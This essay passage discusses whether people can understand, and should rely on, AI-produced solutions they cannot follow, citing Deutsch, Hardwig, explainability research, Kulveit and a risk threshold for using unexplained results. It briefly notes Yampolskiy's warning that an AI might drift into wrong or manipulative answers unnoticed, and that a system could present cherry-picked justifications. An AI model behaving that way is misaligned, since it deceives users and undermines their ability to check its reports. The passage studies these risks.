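Deutsch's dilemma also leaves out a possibility that the philosophers Vlerick and Boudry (2017) describe in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, which is that people could have a correct theory that no one will ever grasp. They are replying to Colin McGinn, who holds that humans can never find the true explanation of how brains produce consciousness. In their view, his arguments show at most that the explanation would baffle people, who might still be able to write it down.

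Such a theory need not be anything like a myth. Nobody could explain the whole Riemann proof on the day of its release, yet there was nothing arbitrary about it. Computers can therefore help people to obtain a correct result without helping them grasp it. (People may still come to grasp this one.)

The science writer John Horgan objects on other grounds in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*. He argues that natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction rather than for understanding black holes, and that physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, even though it doesn't make sense to them. The argument from evolution seems too broad, since natural selection didn't prepare people for algebra either, and they can understand it. Quantum mechanics is also a doubtful example, because Krenn's team used it to explain MELVIN's strangest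 design and then to plan new experiments, which counts as understanding even if the theory still feels strange.

Even if Deutsch is right, people may never understand some solutions. He mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but never will because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process. Similarly, if a solution takes 30 years of study to understand, nobody might want to understand it enough to do the work.

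No experiment is likely to settle the general dispute. If people fail to understand a solution, Deutsch can say they need more time or better tools, and if they succeed, Yampolskiy can say they couldn't have understood a solution from a more advanced AI. Experiments can still show what people learn from particular systems, as when four grandmasters got better at solving puzzles based on AlphaZero's concepts.

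### Understanding spread over many people

A group may be able to understand a solution that is too large for one person. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a similar case, a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Hardwig argued that each could still have good reason to believe the result, because each had good reason to think that the others had evidence for their parts. He concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it themselves, or the group knows it and no single member does.

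This gives some support to NIST's suggestion that trained specialists interpret AI systems for everyone else. A layperson who defers to a competent specialist is reasonable, and she may do worse by trying to judge the evidence herself. Most people already rely on specialists in this way. A reader commented on the website of the science publisher Asimov Press that many more people benefit from relativity through GPS than understand the theory.

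People can gain beliefs by trusting others more easily than they can gain understanding that way, though. If a physicist tells a driver that satellite clocks need a correction for relativity, the driver can reasonably believe it, but he can't work out the correction for a different orbit. His trust also depends on someone being able to work it out. With GPS, the driver relies on engineers, who rely on physicists, who can explain the theory. In the first days of the Riemann proof, mathematicians themselves relied on programs, so the public had good reason to believe the theorem, but nobody could tell them why it was true.

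Whether a group can understand something that no single member understands depends on how well the members can combine what they know. Suppose three specialists each understand one part of a proof. The first part shows that some quantity is at most 8, the second works for any quantity up to 10, and the third uses the result of the second. Someone then asks whether the method solves a related problem. The first specialist finds that the quantity can now reach 12, and the second says that her part fails above 10. Together they have learned that the method does not work on the new problem without changes, and which part fails. Comprehension requires using a reason on a new problem, and they have done this, so it seems fair to say that the group understands this much.

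But suppose the original proof has a simpler idea that makes all three parts unnecessary. Someone who understood the whole proof might see that idea, but three people who exchange only limits and results probably would not. A group can therefore understand a solution well enough to verify and adapt it, yet miss the idea that would let one person teach it.

In the discussion of the Go program, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests a modest goal, an explanation in which people can follow each part even if the whole is enormous. Such an explanation would be useful to a team that needs to find an error. But if nobody knows which parts matter, dividing the parts among a thousand readers won't help them find out.

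### The dispute over using solutions nobody understands

If some solutions can never be understood, people still have to decide whether to use them. Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues (2021), in *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems*, argue against rejecting a solution merely because people do not thoroughly understand it. Two of them work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which has good reason to be cautious about unreliable systems.

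Their main example is move 37. They say nobody could have convinced an observer in advance that it was the right way to win. They expect people to need more such solutions as the world becomes more complex, for instance to predict a threat that nobody has foreseen. These solutions can't be explained in terms of earlier experience because they depart from it. A rule against using them would therefore waste much of what AI can offer.

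Leventi-Peetz and colleagues also doubt that explanations could keep up with systems that produce results continuously, and they ask whether a guarantee of very few errors could replace explanations. This would be reasonable if anyone could give the guarantee, but they also write that nobody can safely quantify how well such systems predict under real conditions. In one of their examples, an image classifier recognised a panda with 57.7% confidence, then called it a gibbon with 99% confidence after someone changed the image too slightly to matter to a person. Users could not have foreseen this from a low error rate on ordinary images.

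Move 37 is also a convenient example because it came from a game that AlphaGo won. AlphaGo also played strange moves in the fourth game, after falling behind, and some of them were bad. An observer who had learned from move 37 to trust moves she couldn't understand would have trusted the bad ones too. Mistakes in a Go match do little harm, so AlphaGo's developers could let it play and see what happened.

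How reliable a solution needs to be depends on what people stand to gain or lose. Let p be the probability that it works, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it fails, both compared with what people would do otherwise. Using it is worthwhile on average if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

A bad dinner may do about as much harm as a good one does good, so a cook should try a strange recipe if she thinks it more likely than not to succeed. If failure would do 999 times as much harm as success would do good, the probability of success has to be above 99.9%. To be 95% confident of this from tests alone, people would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. They can run that many trials of a valve setting in a good simulator, but they can carry out a plan to cool the atmosphere only once.

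The case for refusing a solution that nobody understands is strongest when mistakes could do serious harm and nobody can run enough tests. A reason that people understand may then be the only good evidence, because it connects the new solution to things they have already tested. Without it, they have only the system's record on other problems, which may not carry over. Even then, refusal is not always right, because a patient who will die without treatment has less to lose from an unexplained drug than a healthy person does.

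Medicine has long accepted testing in place of understanding. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Carter points out that millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. The drug came out of a long series of experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. Carter worries that AI systems may produce so many results, in such unfamiliar concepts, that people cannot tell which ones to test. He proposes a "translation layer" of AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries to human researchers. This could help researchers choose what to test, but somebody would have to check the translations, as Bastounis and colleagues found with the Navier–Stokes proof.

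Another comment at Asimov Press raises a difficulty that translation may not solve. People can tell that a chess program is strong by seeing it win. But if an AI claimed that a result was true for reasons no human could follow, and no experiment that people understand could test it, they could accept it only on faith. They would lose little by rejecting such a claim, because they could not tell it from a mistake.

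Yampolskiy warns that if people grow used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation, they will not notice when it starts to give wrong or manipulative ones. Tests can catch many wrong answers, but only on the points that somebody thought to test, as with Urania's detectors.

### The cost of demanding explanations

If people respond to these risks by always insisting on an explanation, they may get bad ones. *Limits to Legibility* (Kulveit, 2022) is mainly about human reasoning but uses AlphaGo as a model. People can follow the lines of play in AlphaGo's search, but its neural network contributes something more like a feeling about each position, drawn from a huge number of games. AlphaGo could easily show a few lines of play selected because they agree with that feeling. A viewer might find them convincing and still have only a superficial idea of why the program chose the move.

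Kulveit thinks people also reach conclusions by intuition and then produce arguments that played little part in their decisions. A strong demand for explanations encourages them to invent more such arguments. It can also make them worse at their work. For example, a Go grandmaster who played only moves he could justify would become a much weaker player.

He also describes a less obvious danger, that someone may refute the invented argument and then abandon a correct conclusion. The false factorisation that Bastounis and colleagues gave to GPT-6 Astra shows how this could happen in mathematics. A reader who found the error in that written proof might have rejected the claim, which was true. The experiments on overreliance mostly measured how often people accept wrong answers, but a bad explanation can also lead them to reject a right one.

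Kulveit recommends being open about the source of a judgement when its reasons are hard to state. A person can say that she has a bad feeling about a plan, that the feeling comes from experience with about a hundred people, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. An AI's developers could likewise report what they trained it on and how often its unexplained suggestions have worked. This is more honest than inventing a reason, and it may be enough when little is at stake. For a high-stakes decision, people would also need to know whether the earlier suggestions resembled the new one, which can be hard to judge without some idea of why any of them worked.
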